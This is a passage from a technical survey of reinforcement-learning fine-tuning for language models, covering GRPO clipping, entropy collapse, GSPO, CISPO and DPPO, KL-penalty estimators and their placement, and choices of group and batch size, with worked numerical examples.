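2. At the second update the ratio is 1.4, which is above 1.2, so the token's gradient is zero. Nothing pulls the probability back to 0.60.
3. Other tokens still have gradients, and they change the same weights. The token's probability can keep rising as a side effect.
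4. When the policy samples the next batch, its new probability becomes the old one in the ratio. The ratio returns to 1, and the token can rise by another 20% before clipping starts.

Lian describes the same weakness in terms of the clipped objective. It is flat past the limit, so a policy far outside the range scores as well as one on its edge. A penalty on the divergence would give the nearer policy a higher score.

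The limit is also proportional to the token's starting probability, so it affects rare and common tokens very differently. With a clip range of 0.2, a token that starts at probability 0.01 reaches its upper limit at 0.012. A token that starts at 0.9 can't reach its upper limit, because the limit would be 1.08 and probabilities can't exceed 1. The same is true of any token that starts above $1/1.2$, or about 0.83.

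Clipping therefore mostly affects unlikely tokens. In *DAPO*, the tokens that hit the upper limit had a mean probability below 0.2. Qi and colleagues found that such tokens typically had probabilities below 0.15 in their GRPO run. The 50 tokens that their software clipped most often included digits, mathematical symbols and words such as "Wait" and "Since", and they take this as evidence that clipping slows the learning of reasoning steps. But they ranked tokens by the number of times each was clipped, so digits and common words would rank high in any mathematical text because they appear often.

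### Entropy collapse and the asymmetric clip

The formula for entropy, the spread of the policy's next-token probabilities, is:

$$H=-\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

If the policy chooses between two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.33. With probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, it is 0.06. In *entropy collapse*, entropy falls early in training and stays very low. This happened in the first GRPO runs in *DAPO*, and the sampled responses to some prompts became nearly identical.

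*PEAR* (2025) summarises work by Cui and colleagues showing that entropy falls when an update favours tokens with both high probability and high advantage. Such an update raises reward by making the policy more likely to give an answer it already favoured, which reduces the variety that GRPO needs. If the policy answers a question correctly 98% of the time, all 16 responses in a group are correct with probability $0.98^{16}$, or 72%, and the policy learns nothing from such a group. If it gives the same wrong answer 98% of the time, it rarely samples a right one to learn from.

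Entropy collapse also affects how much users can rely on the model's confidence. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that the more severely entropy collapsed during a run, the less closely the resulting model's confidence matched its accuracy.

A symmetric clip may contribute to the collapse, because it holds back unlikely tokens while likely ones can rise to near certainty. *DAPO* therefore uses separate limits, with $\epsilon_{\text{high}}=0.28$ above and $\epsilon_{\text{low}}=0.2$ below. A token with probability 0.01 can then rise to 0.0128 in one batch instead of 0.012, and this small difference compounds. If a token rose exactly to its limit in every batch, it would go from 0.01 to 0.5 in 22 batches with a limit of 0.2, and in 16 with 0.28. The lower limit stays at 0.2 because widening it would let the policy push unlikely tokens towards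 zero.

*DAPO* found that raising the upper clip limit kept entropy higher, and *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a report on prolonged training, found the same. *DAPO*'s AIME 2024 score also rose from 36 to 38 with this change, but that is weak evidence of better accuracy, since a different seed could easily move the score by two points.

Qi and colleagues separated the effects of the two limits by training a 1.7-billion-parameter model with GRPO and removing one or both limits for tokens with probability below 0.1. Without the upper limit, entropy stayed high but the model learned only slightly faster. Without the lower limit, it learned much faster at first, but its reward then dropped as entropy collapsed. With both removed, learning was fast and stable. The higher upper limit therefore seems to preserve variety more than it speeds up learning, and the lower limit matters more than *DAPO* suggests.

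Adding an entropy bonus to the loss is a more direct remedy, but it can lower accuracy. In Lian's PPO runs, the version with the bonus moved further from its reference policy and scored consistently worse over 520 steps.

### Too much entropy

Entropy can also grow until the policy's text becomes erratic. Qi and colleagues used an upper limit of 0.27 in five larger GRPO experiments. Entropy became excessively high in all five, and training collapsed in one. An upper limit that prevents entropy collapse in one run can therefore be too loose for another. Entropy also depends on how the loss averages over tokens. In *DAPO*, averaging within each response first put little penalty on long, repetitive responses, and entropy and length both grew.

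Greedy evaluation can hide this problem. In the web-agent runs with a KL penalty, the entropy of the next token rose from about 0.01 to between 4.9 and 7.7. An entropy of 4.9 is equivalent to choosing evenly among 134 tokens. The most likely token stayed the same, so the greedy scores barely changed, but sampled output would have been much worse. A team that will deploy a model with sampling should also evaluate it that way.

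### GSPO: one ratio for the whole response

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, argue that GRPO clips the wrong quantity. The reward applies to a whole response, while GRPO computes and clips a separate ratio for each token. Each ratio is noisy because it rests on a single sampled token, and they blame this noise for collapses in large models. They report that after such a collapse, returning to an earlier checkpoint and carefully retuning the clip range did not save the run.

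Their method, GSPO, gives the whole response a single ratio:

$$s_i=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}=\exp\left(\frac1{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\log\rho_{i,t}\right)$$

The ratio $s_i$ is the geometric mean of the token ratios. GSPO replaces $\rho_{i,t}$ with $s_i$ in the clipped objective, so it keeps or drops the gradient of an entire response. Zheng, Liu and colleagues set the clip limits at $3\times10^{-4}$ below 1 and $4\times10^{-4}$ above it. For GRPO on the same model, they used 0.2 and 0.27.

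A clip range chosen for GRPO is unsuitable for GSPO because the mean of many ratios moves far less than individual ratios do. For a response of 1,000 tokens to reach $s_i=1.2$, its probability would have to rise by a factor of $1.2^{1000}$, or about $10^{79}$, so a limit of 0.2 would almost never take effect. At $s_i=1.0004$, the response has become $1.0004^{1000}=1.49$ times as likely, which an ordinary update can produce. Using a GSPO limit in GRPO would clip far too early. With an upper limit of $4\times10^{-4}$, a token with probability 0.50 would lose its gradient at 0.5002.

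The same limit allows more total change in longer responses. At 10,000 tokens, a response can become 55 times as likely before $s_i$ reaches 1.0004. A team that changes its typical response length may need to tune the limit again.

*Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026), which proposes a rival method, points out two weaknesses of using a single ratio for a whole response. Suppose one token in a 1,000-token response doubles in probability and the others don't change. The ratio becomes $2^{1/1000}=1.0007$, so if the advantage is positive, the clip removes the gradient from all 1,000 tokens. If another token's probability halves at the same time, the ratio stays at 1 and the clip limits neither change. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026), which also proposes a rival method, adds that GSPO often needs tight limits that can slow learning.

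In experiments by Zheng, Liu and colleagues, GSPO dropped about a hundred times as large a share of tokens as GRPO but scored better for the same compute. They trained a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts (the experts) for each token. After one update, about 10% of the experts chosen for the same response had changed. This makes the ratios of single tokens jump, while their average stays steadier. Unlike GSPO, GRPO needed an extra procedure to keep the choice of experts fixed.

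A test from another group suggests that the ratio is useful mainly for choosing which responses to drop. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) trained the same kind of model using GSPO's clipping, with and without weighting the gradient by $s_i$. The reward curves mostly overlapped. This is expected if the limits are as tight as those above, because any response within them has a weight between 0.9997 and 1.0004.

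### CISPO and DPPO

Chen and colleagues' CISPO (2025) keeps the gradient of every token and caps only its weight. In the form that Qi and colleagues tested, the gradient is

$$\mathbb E\left[\sum_t \min(\rho_t,C)\,\hat A_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\right]$$

where $C$ is the cap, 3 in one set of experiments and 5 in another. An unlikely token whose probability has risen fivefold keeps contributing, but with a weight of 3 instead of 5. The cap stops single tokens from dominating an update. It doesn't stop the policy from moving further and further from the one that wrote the samples.

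Qi and colleagues propose DPPO, which limits the change in probability itself instead of the ratio. It multiplies each token's term $\rho_t\hat A_t$ by a switch:

$$M_t=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \hat A_t>0,\ \rho_t>1 \text{ and } D_t>\delta\\ 0 & \text{if } \hat A_t<0,\ \rho_t<1 \text{ and } D_t>\delta\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In the simplest version, $D_t=|\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)-\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)|$ and $\delta$ is a threshold such as 0.15. Comparing the two policies over the whole vocabulary would be ideal, but it takes too much memory. A version that also tracked the 20 most likely tokens did about as well as the simple one.

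The next table shows four tokens under the settings from one of their experiments. The limits are 0.2 and 0.28 for GRPO, $C=3$ for CISPO and $\delta=0.15$ for DPPO. Each entry is the weight on the token's gradient before it is multiplied by the advantage.

| Change in probability | Advantage | GRPO | CISPO | DPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.05 | Positive | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.80 to 0.98 | Positive | 1.23 | 1.23 | 0 |
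| 0.99 to 0.80 | Negative | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 |
| 0.010 to 0.005 | Negative | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

GRPO stops the two small changes and lets the two large ones continue, while DPPO does the reverse. DPPO's result depends on $\delta$. At 0.2, the value Qi and colleagues used in most of their larger experiments, DPPO would let all four changes continue.

The first comparison used 1,460 mathematics problems that the starting model, with 1.5 billion parameters, could already solve, so a stable method should approach 100% accuracy. DPPO came close, but CISPO and a version with neither clip nor cap collapsed despite a low learning rate.

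They then looked for the smallest restriction that would save the run with neither clip nor cap. Blocking updates that lowered a token's probability by 0.5 or more after a below-average response was enough, and these were at most 0.5% of updates. This is a good argument for having some limit, but it doesn't favour DPPO over GRPO, because GRPO with a lower limit of 0.2 already blocks such updates. It stops a token's gradient once the token has lost a fifth of its probability, which is a drop of at most 0.2.

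### How sensitive are the thresholds?

A threshold needs much less tuning if it works over a wide range of values. Qi and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base on the *DAPO* mathematics problems. DPPO performed about equally well with $\delta$ at 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20, and a version that measures $D_t$ as a KL divergence also did well at 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15. The curves differed more for GRPO, where they fixed the lower limit at 0.2 and varied the upper one, and every GRPO setting did worse than every DPPO setting.

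This test comes from the paper that introduced DPPO, which also set the range of values for each method. Any method looks sensitive if the range is wide enough, so the result is stronger evidence that DPPO is easy to tune between 0.10 and 0.20 than that GRPO is hard to tune. The paper's results for CISPO need the same caution. CISPO also collapsed in one of the larger experiments, but Khatri and colleagues, who had no stake in DPPO, adopted it for their large-scale recipe.

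DPPO also raised reward faster than GRPO when the reward came from a learned reward model. At step 150, DPPO's 4-billion-parameter policy had a length-adjusted win rate of 80.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a model judges open-ended answers, compared with 77.1% for GRPO. By step 450, DPPO's reward had risen from 51 to 70, but its AlpacaEval score had fallen. Better control of the update had not prevented over-optimisation, and an optimiser that raises the reward faster may over-optimise sooner.

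## Choosing the KL penalty: coefficient, estimator and placement

The KL penalty depends on the policy's total distance from the reference policy, whereas clipping depends only on how far the policy has moved since the start of the current batch. In RLHF, the penalty's main purpose is to keep the policy near the kind of text the reward model was trained on, because the model's scores become unreliable elsewhere. A team has to choose the size of the penalty coefficient, how to estimate the divergence from samples, and whether to put the estimate in the reward or in the loss. Some combinations of estimator and placement apply no penalty at all, and one can push the policy away from the reference.

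### How large a coefficient

A large coefficient $\beta$ holds the policy close to the reference and a small one allows more aggressive pursuit of the reward, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains. The policy that maximises reward minus penalty is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Suppose the reference policy answers a problem correctly 20% of the time, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The best policy is then right 40% of the time at $\beta=1$, 88% at $\beta=0.3$ and 99.98% at $\beta=0.1$. (The earlier figure of 68% at $\beta=1$ was higher because GRPO's division by the standard deviation enlarges the reward.)

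By this calculation, always being right requires a divergence of only ln 5, or about 1.6, so a coefficient of 0.1 gives a penalty of only 0.16. But a real policy also changes its wording, length and format, and those changes increase the divergence. At $\beta=0.1$, a divergence of 50, like that in one of the failed summarisation runs, gives a penalty of 5, which is five times the reward for a right answer. The right coefficient therefore depends on the scale of the reward and the length of the responses, and a value copied from an RLHF run may be far too large for a checker that gives 0 or 1.

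Instead of fixing the coefficient, a team can choose a target divergence and adjust the coefficient during training to stay near it. In the PPO paper, Schulman and colleagues double $\beta$ when the measured divergence is more than 1.5 times the target, and halve it when the divergence is below the target divided by 1.5. They used this rule to limit the distance from the old policy, but a team can also apply it to a reference policy. The team still has to choose the target, and because the objective now changes during the run, the total reward at step 100 is no longer comparable with the total at step 1,000.

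Another option is to keep $\beta$ fixed and occasionally replace the reference with the current policy. If each round reaches its optimum, $k$ rounds multiply the original reference by $\exp(kr/\beta)$, which is the same as training once with a coefficient of $\beta/k$. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested this equivalence and found that it held for the reward model's score, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets than with a lower coefficient. The formula doesn't account for this difference because it describes only the final policy.

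### Three estimators and two placements

Computing the divergence exactly would mean summing over every possible response. The software therefore estimates it from the tokens that the policy sampled. For a sampled token, let $u=\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$ be the token's probability under the reference divided by its probability under the policy. The three common estimators, which John Schulman described in a blog post, are

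$$k_1=-\log u,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12(\log u)^2,\qquad k_3=u-1-\log u$$

If a policy chooses tokens A and B with probabilities (0.5, 0.5) and the reference chooses them with probabilities (0.25, 0.75), the true KL divergence of the policy from the reference is $0.5\ln2+0.5\ln\frac23=0.144$.

| Estimator | If the policy samples A ($u=0.5$) | If it samples B ($u=1.5$) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | 0.693 | −0.405 | 0.144 |
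| $k_2$ | 0.240 | 0.082 | 0.161 |
| $k_3$ | 0.193 | 0.095 | 0.144 |

Both $k_1$ and $k_3$ are unbiased, meaning they average to the true value. $k_3$ is also never negative and varies much less between samples, so it is a good choice for measuring the divergence.

The KL estimate can go in the reward or in the loss. RLHF with PPO, as in InstructGPT, subtracts $\beta k_1$ from the reward and treats it as a constant when computing the gradient. GRPO adds $\beta k_3$ to the loss and differentiates through it.

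### Why an unbiased estimate can give a biased gradient

The policy's parameters affect the expected estimate in two ways: they change the estimate for each token, and they change how often the policy samples that token. By the product rule,

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb E[\hat k]=\underbrace{\mathbb E[\nabla_\theta\hat k]}_{\text{estimate in the loss}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E[\hat k\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta]}_{\text{estimate in the reward}}$$

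Automatic differentiation doesn't propagate gradients through the sampling step, so placing the KL estimate in the loss gives only the first term of the gradient, and placing it in the reward gives only the second. Either placement alone therefore generally gives a biased gradient.

The derivative of $k_1$ is $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, which doesn't depend on the reference policy and averages to zero because probabilities always sum to 1. All of the gradient is therefore in the second term, so $k_1$ is correct in the reward but has no effect on average in the loss.

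In the two-token example, let a single logit $\theta$ control the choice, with $\pi_\theta(A)=\sigma(\theta)$. At $\theta=0$, $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. With $k_1$ in the reward, the expected gradient is

$$0.5\times0.693\times0.5+0.5\times(-0.405)\times(-0.5)=0.275$$

which is the true gradient. With $k_3$ in the loss, each token's coefficient is $1-u$, or 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, and the average is 0.25. With $k_3$ in the reward, it is $0.25\times(0.193-0.095)=0.025$. The last two add up to 0.275, as the product rule requires.

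The errors are larger when the policy is far from the reference. In the second column below, the policy has almost stopped choosing A, while the reference still chooses it half the time.

| Expected gradient of the penalty | Policy (0.5, 0.5), reference (0.25, 0.75) | Policy (0.01, 0.99), reference (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| True divergence | 0.275 | −0.045 |
| $k_1$ in reward | 0.275 | −0.045 |
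| $k_1$ in loss | 0 | 0 |
| $k_2$ in loss | 0.275 | −0.045 |
| $k_3$ in loss | 0.250 | −0.490 |
| $k_3$ in reward | 0.025 | +0.445 |

Training moves $\theta$ against the gradient of the penalty, so a negative gradient makes A more likely. In the second case, using $k_3$ in the loss gives a gradient with the correct sign but about 11 times too large. Using $k_3$ in the reward makes A even rarer, because the estimate is positive whenever the two policies disagree. It therefore penalises the policy for choosing A, even though the reference would choose A more often.

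Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, showed that $k_3$ in the loss follows the gradient of the *forward* KL divergence, which averages over the reference's choices instead of the policy's. The two divergences agree only when the policy matches the reference, so training with a reward settles on a different policy. If a response were a single choice and the reference were right 20% of the time, their formulas would give these final success rates:

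| Coefficient | Intended penalty | $k_3$ in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 45% |
| 0.3 | 88% | 78% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 92% |
| 0.05 | Over 99.99% | 96% |

The same coefficient can therefore mean different amounts of restraint under different estimators.

Tang and Munos also point out that a penalty on each token in the loss ignores the future. An early token changes everything the policy writes next, and so the divergence at later positions. The correct gradient for a response of $T$ tokens charges each token for its own log-ratio and all later ones:

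$$\mathbb E\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\sum_{s=t}^{T}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_s\mid x,y_{<s})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_s\mid x,y_{<s})}\right)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right]$$

Even $k_2$ in the loss, which has the right gradient for a single token, keeps only the term with $s=t$.

These errors don't always matter in practice. When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the MATH dataset at $\beta=0.001$, $k_3$ in the loss and the correct gradient gave a similar trade-off between reward and divergence. They suggest that the policy stayed close enough to the reference for the two divergences to behave alike. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, where the divergence starts out large. The correct single-token gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while $k_3$ in the loss reduced it little. A gradient that also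 included the later tokens reduced it faster.

### *A Comedy of Estimators*

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) ran the most complete test of these combinations in *A Comedy of Estimators*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 MATH problems, with KL coefficients of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. Every update used fresh samples, with five responses per prompt and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. Each response's advantage was its reward minus the average reward of the other four, a baseline called RLOO. Final accuracies are averages over 32 samples per question and three seeds.

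| Penalty | Fresh samples | Asynchronous training |
|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ in reward | Stable | Stable |
| $k_3$ in loss | Stable | Stable |
| $k_1$ in loss | Unstable in several runs | Unstable |
| $k_3$ in reward | Partial or complete collapse at every coefficient | Unstable |
| None | Stable | Unstable |

With $k_1$ in the loss, Llama was unstable at every coefficient except 0.1. Qwen was more stable, though the paper describes its $\beta=0.1$ run as stable in the text but unstable in a figure caption. The stable runs performed about as well as runs with no penalty, as expected, because the penalty's gradient averages to zero. Noise in that gradient probably caused the instability in the other runs. Differentiating $k_1$ has the same effect as subtracting $\beta$ from every token's advantage, and this effect cancels only over many samples. At $\beta=1$, the subtracted amount is as large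 as the reward.

The collapses with $k_3$ in the reward fit the second case in the two-token example, where the penalty pushes the policy further from the reference. With $k_3$ in the loss, the gradient is also biased, but training was stable. This gradient has the wrong size but still pushes each token's probability towards the reference.

$k_1$ in the reward gave the more accurate models. At $\beta=0.05$, it beat $k_3$ in the loss by these relative margins:

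| Model | Mathematics | College physics, chemistry and biology |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.2% | 19.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.9% | 3.7% |

Shah and colleagues attribute the gains to the unbiased gradient. In a further test, they used $k_3$ in both the reward and the loss, which restores the missing term. This also outperformed $k_3$ in the loss alone, which supports their explanation.

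The size of the advantage may not carry over to other settings. In both stable configurations, accuracy improved as $\beta$ fell to 0.05, the lowest value in these runs. Part of the gap could arise because $k_3$ in the loss constrains the policy more at the same coefficient, as in the table of success rates. With a coefficient of 0.001, Tang and Munos saw little difference in the reward reached for a given divergence. Shah and colleagues also compared the entropy and forward divergence of their two stable configurations, but neither measure explained the difference in accuracy.

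In the asynchronous runs, the policy kept training while the sampler was still generating responses, so it learned from samples several updates old. Qwen3-4B trained for up to 350 steps on Countdown, a puzzle where the goal is to reach a target number by arithmetic, with $\beta=0.005$ and staleness settings of 5, 10 and 20. Training became unstable without a penalty. Putting either $k_1$ in the reward or $k_3$ in the loss kept it stable, even though no configuration has an unbiased gradient on stale samples. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern on MATH with a staleness setting of 10, and $k_1$ in the reward again gave higher final accuracy.

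### The same placement can collapse under GRPO

The winning configuration may not work with GRPO. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 30 billion parameters on about 12,000 mathematics problems, and all three collapsed when the KL penalty was in the reward.

The likely reason is GRPO's normalisation. If all eight responses to a prompt are right and there is no penalty, every advantage is zero. Now suppose there is a penalty, and seven of the responses have a divergence of 2.0 from the reference while one has 2.1. The penalised rewards differ by only $0.1\beta$, but dividing by their standard deviation cancels $\beta$. The eighth response gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get +0.38 each, whether $\beta$ is 1 or 0.001. A tiny difference in wording then has as much influence as a wrong answer, and lowering the coefficient can't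 fix it. Shah and colleagues avoided this because neither RLOO nor the GRPO variant in their asynchronous Countdown runs divides by the standard deviation.

Yao and colleagues therefore compute the normalised advantage from the checker's reward alone and subtract the penalty afterwards:

$$\hat A_{i,t}=\hat A_i^{\text{GRPO}}-\beta\sum_{s=t}^{|y_i|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,s}\mid x,y_{i,<s})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{i,s}\mid x,y_{i,<s})}$$

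This charges each token for the divergence that follows it without letting the penalty distort the comparison between responses. They measured pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 answers is right. The averages over their six mathematics benchmarks are:

| Model | No penalty | $k_3$ in loss | Penalty after normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 49.5% | 50.9% | 52.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 59.1% | 68.3% | 66.6% |
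| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 64.6% | 61.8% | 72.6% |

The new method did best on the smallest and largest models, while $k_3$ in the loss did best on the middle one. The reported standard deviations appear to come from resampling answers rather than repeating the training, so training with another seed might change the ranking.

Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, argue instead for leaving out the future terms when reasoning traces are long and rewards are reliable, so that each token is penalised only for its own divergence, even though this isn't the gradient of the stated objective. When training a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search engine, they got an average accuracy of 31.2% with GRPO and 10.6% with WARP, a method that penalises the divergence of the whole response. This compares two complete methods, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the future terms.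 The results from Yao and colleagues show that those terms can help when the penalty is kept out of the normalisation.

### Correcting $k_3$ in the loss

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on an open model from the company that introduced GRPO, keeps the penalty in the loss but multiplies $k_3$ by the importance ratio:

$$\hat k=\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}}\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-1\right)$$

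On fresh samples, the ratio equals 1, so it doesn't change the estimate's value, but differentiating it adds the missing second term to the gradient. In the first two-token example, the gradient rises from 0.25 to the correct 0.275. On stale samples, the ratio also corrects for an older policy having chosen the token.

According to the report, plain $k_3$ makes updates noisy when a sampled token has become much less likely under the policy than under the reference. Suppose a token's probability under the policy was 0.01 when it was sampled and is now 0.001, while its probability under the reference is 0.1. Plain $k_3$ raises the token's log-probability with a weight of $u-1=0.1/0.001-1=99$. With the correction, the weight is $(0.001/0.01)\times\ln100=0.46$.

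Others have used $k_2$ in the loss, which gives the same gradient on fresh samples. *Towards Transparent RAG* (2025) made this change to GRPO. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) did so because it compares whole responses, and $k_3$'s exponential can become very large over a whole response. If the reference's log-probability for a response is 10 higher than the policy's, $k_3$ is about 22,000 and $k_2$ is 50. verl has an option that reports the value of $k_3$ but uses the gradient of $k_2$, as Yao and colleagues describe. The token-by-token corrections still omit each token's effect on later tokens.

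### Keeping or dropping the penalty

Several large reasoning runs, including *DAPO* and the baseline of Khatri and colleagues, use no KL penalty. According to Shah and colleagues, *DAPO* drops it to let the policy explore more freely and to save the memory that a reference model needs. The main reason for a penalty in RLHF is that the reward model can become unreliable when the policy writes differently from the reference, and this doesn't apply to a checker that compares answers with a known solution. *DeepSeek-V3.2* found that a weak penalty or none can give better results in some domains, such as mathematics. In a test by Shah and colleagues on predicting the inputs and outputs of programs, training without a penalty worked best.

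The case for keeping the KL penalty is clearest with a learned reward, where over-optimisation is a known risk. Judging by the asynchronous runs, the penalty also helps when data is stale. Zhang and Ba report that they needed a small penalty to prevent collapse when they trained all of a model's weights. They used GRPO with a raised upper clip limit, much as *DAPO* did without a penalty, so the need for one must depend on something else in the setup. The effect also varied between models in Yao and colleagues' experiments, where adding $k_3$ to the loss raised the average by 9.2 points for one model and lowered it by 2.7 for another.

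There is less evidence that the penalty preserves abilities outside the training task. Shah and colleagues trained their models on mathematics and then tested them on science questions, where a larger coefficient also lowered scores. But better reasoning may also help with science questions, so this test would not show whether the models had become worse at translation or conversation.

Later work has not settled the choice either. Zhang and Ba cite DeepSeek-V3.2 and a Kimi model from Moonshot AI as large runs that kept a penalty, while the training library Prime-RL seems to have removed its KL loss term, according to Shah and colleagues. Zhang and Ba also make the penalty less restrictive by using a moving average of the policy's own weights as the reference, which then slowly follows the policy. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this raised the average on six mathematics benchmarks from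 50.3% to 52.8%.

For mathematics with a reliable checker and fresh samples, it makes sense to start without a penalty but still log the KL divergence as a warning signal. For a learned reward with PPO, it is reasonable to start with $k_1$ in the reward and a coefficient near 0.05. With GRPO, the penalty should go in the loss rather than the reward, with $k_2$ or the corrected $k_3$ as the estimator. For asynchronous training, a coefficient of 0.005, which worked on Countdown, is a sensible first value.

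A library's configuration names are not enough to confirm which penalty it applies. In verl, `use_kl_in_reward` selects the placement and a separate setting selects the estimator. A short test is to run the two-token example through the library's loss function, average the gradient over A and B, and check that the penalty contributes $0.275\beta$.

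## Choosing the batch: group size, reuse of samples and averaging

The learning rate, clip range and KL penalty control how far the policy moves, while the batch affects how good the direction is. The term "batch size" can obscure four separate choices: how many prompts go into a step, how many responses the policy writes to each prompt, how many updates the optimiser makes before the policy writes new responses, and how the software averages the loss over tokens. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, report a batch size of 1,024, which is 128 prompts with 8 responses each. In their GRPO runs on the simulated shopping website, Li and colleagues collected 256 responses at a time, 16 to each of 16 questions, and split them into four minibatches of 64, so the batch size could reasonably be given as 16, 64 or 256.

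### Groups without signal

GRPO learns nothing from the reward on a prompt if every response in the group scores the same. With a 0-or-1 reward, a success rate of $p$ and $G$ independent responses, this happens with probability

$$p^G+(1-p)^G$$

| Success rate | 4 responses | 8 responses | 16 responses | 64 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 96% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 5% or 95% | 81% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
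| 20% or 80% | 41% | 17% | 3% | Under 0.1% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.8% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

At a 5% success rate, 66% of groups of eight contain no right answer, compared with 44% of groups of sixteen. This is a weaker argument for larger groups than it seems, because they also use more responses. Sixteen responses can make one group of sixteen, with a 56% chance of containing both right and wrong answers, or two groups of eight, which give 0.67 such mixed groups on average. If the advantage is the reward minus the group's mean, the average update is $1-1/G$ times the true policy gradient, where $G$ is the group size, whatever the success rate. Going from 8 to 16 responses per group raises that factor only from 0.875 to 0.94, so any large benefit from larger groups has to come from something other than the size of the average update.

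Groups like these can still change the policy if the reward has a second component. *EFRame* (2025) describes groups in which every answer is wrong but some earn a bonus for length or format. GRPO's normalisation removes the effect of the bonus's size, as it does with a KL penalty in the reward. If one of eight wrong responses gets a format bonus of 0.1, its advantage is +2.65, the same as the only right answer in a group of eight would get. *EFRame* therefore uses plain 0-or-1 rewards where possible. If a team adds a bonus, its filter for uninformative groups should compare correctness, not total reward.

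### What dropping those groups costs

One remedy is to leave a group out of the loss when all its responses get the same reward. *DAPO* also replaces these groups, using *dynamic sampling* to draw more prompts until the batch is full of groups with mixed rewards. At a 5% success rate and eight responses per prompt, getting each mixed group takes about three prompts and 24 responses. At a 1% success rate, it takes about 13 prompts and 104 responses.

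Dropping groups whose responses all receive the same reward also changes the mix of prompts in the batch. Suppose a third of the prompts have a success rate of 50%, a third 5% and a third 1%. With eight responses per prompt, the filtered batch is 71% prompts with the 50% success rate, 24% with the 5% rate and 5% with the 1% rate. The dropped groups had no reward gradient, so the reward gradient already came from this mix before filtering. But a KL penalty or entropy bonus would have applied to all the prompts, and now applies only to the groups that remain. When the software replaces the dropped groups, training also goes through the dataset faster and repeats prompts sooner.

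As the policy improves, the problems it has mastered drop out of the batch, and it might forget them. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, found that models trained only on very hard problems got substantially worse at easier ones. Mixing in problems that the starting model solved 30–60% of the time largely prevented this. Adding problems it solved 60–90% of the time didn't help and sometimes hurt, so dropping problems the model has nearly mastered may do little harm.

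There isn't much evidence that filtering improves accuracy. In Lian's runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the Countdown number puzzle, dynamic sampling added over 25% to the time per step. Accuracy peaked around step 75 and then fell below that of the run without it. Lian suggests that the method removes the right responses to a prompt and keeps the inferior ones. That can't happen under *DAPO*'s rule, which discards whole groups, so the cause of the decline remains unclear. Cheng and colleagues found that filtering reduced the instability that KL and entropy terms caused on hard problems. Removing those terms worked better, so their final recipe has no filter.

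### How many responses per prompt

In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on mathematics with 4, 8, 16 and 32 responses per prompt. For the same number of prompts, 32 gave the lowest test error. That comparison gives large groups an advantage, because generating 32 responses takes eight times as much compute as generating 4. At equal compute, small groups did better on small budgets and large groups on large ones.

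Cheng and colleagues studied the same trade-off with about 120,000 GPU-hours. They write the total number of responses as

$$C=B_p\times n\times M$$

where $B_p$ is the number of prompts per step, $n$ the number of responses per prompt and $M$ the number of updates. With 32 prompts per step, a budget of about a million responses pays for 4,096 updates at $n=8$ but only 64 at $n=512$. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on an easy set of mathematics problems, which the starting model solved 30–60% of the time, and a hard set, which it solved at most 6.25% of the time.

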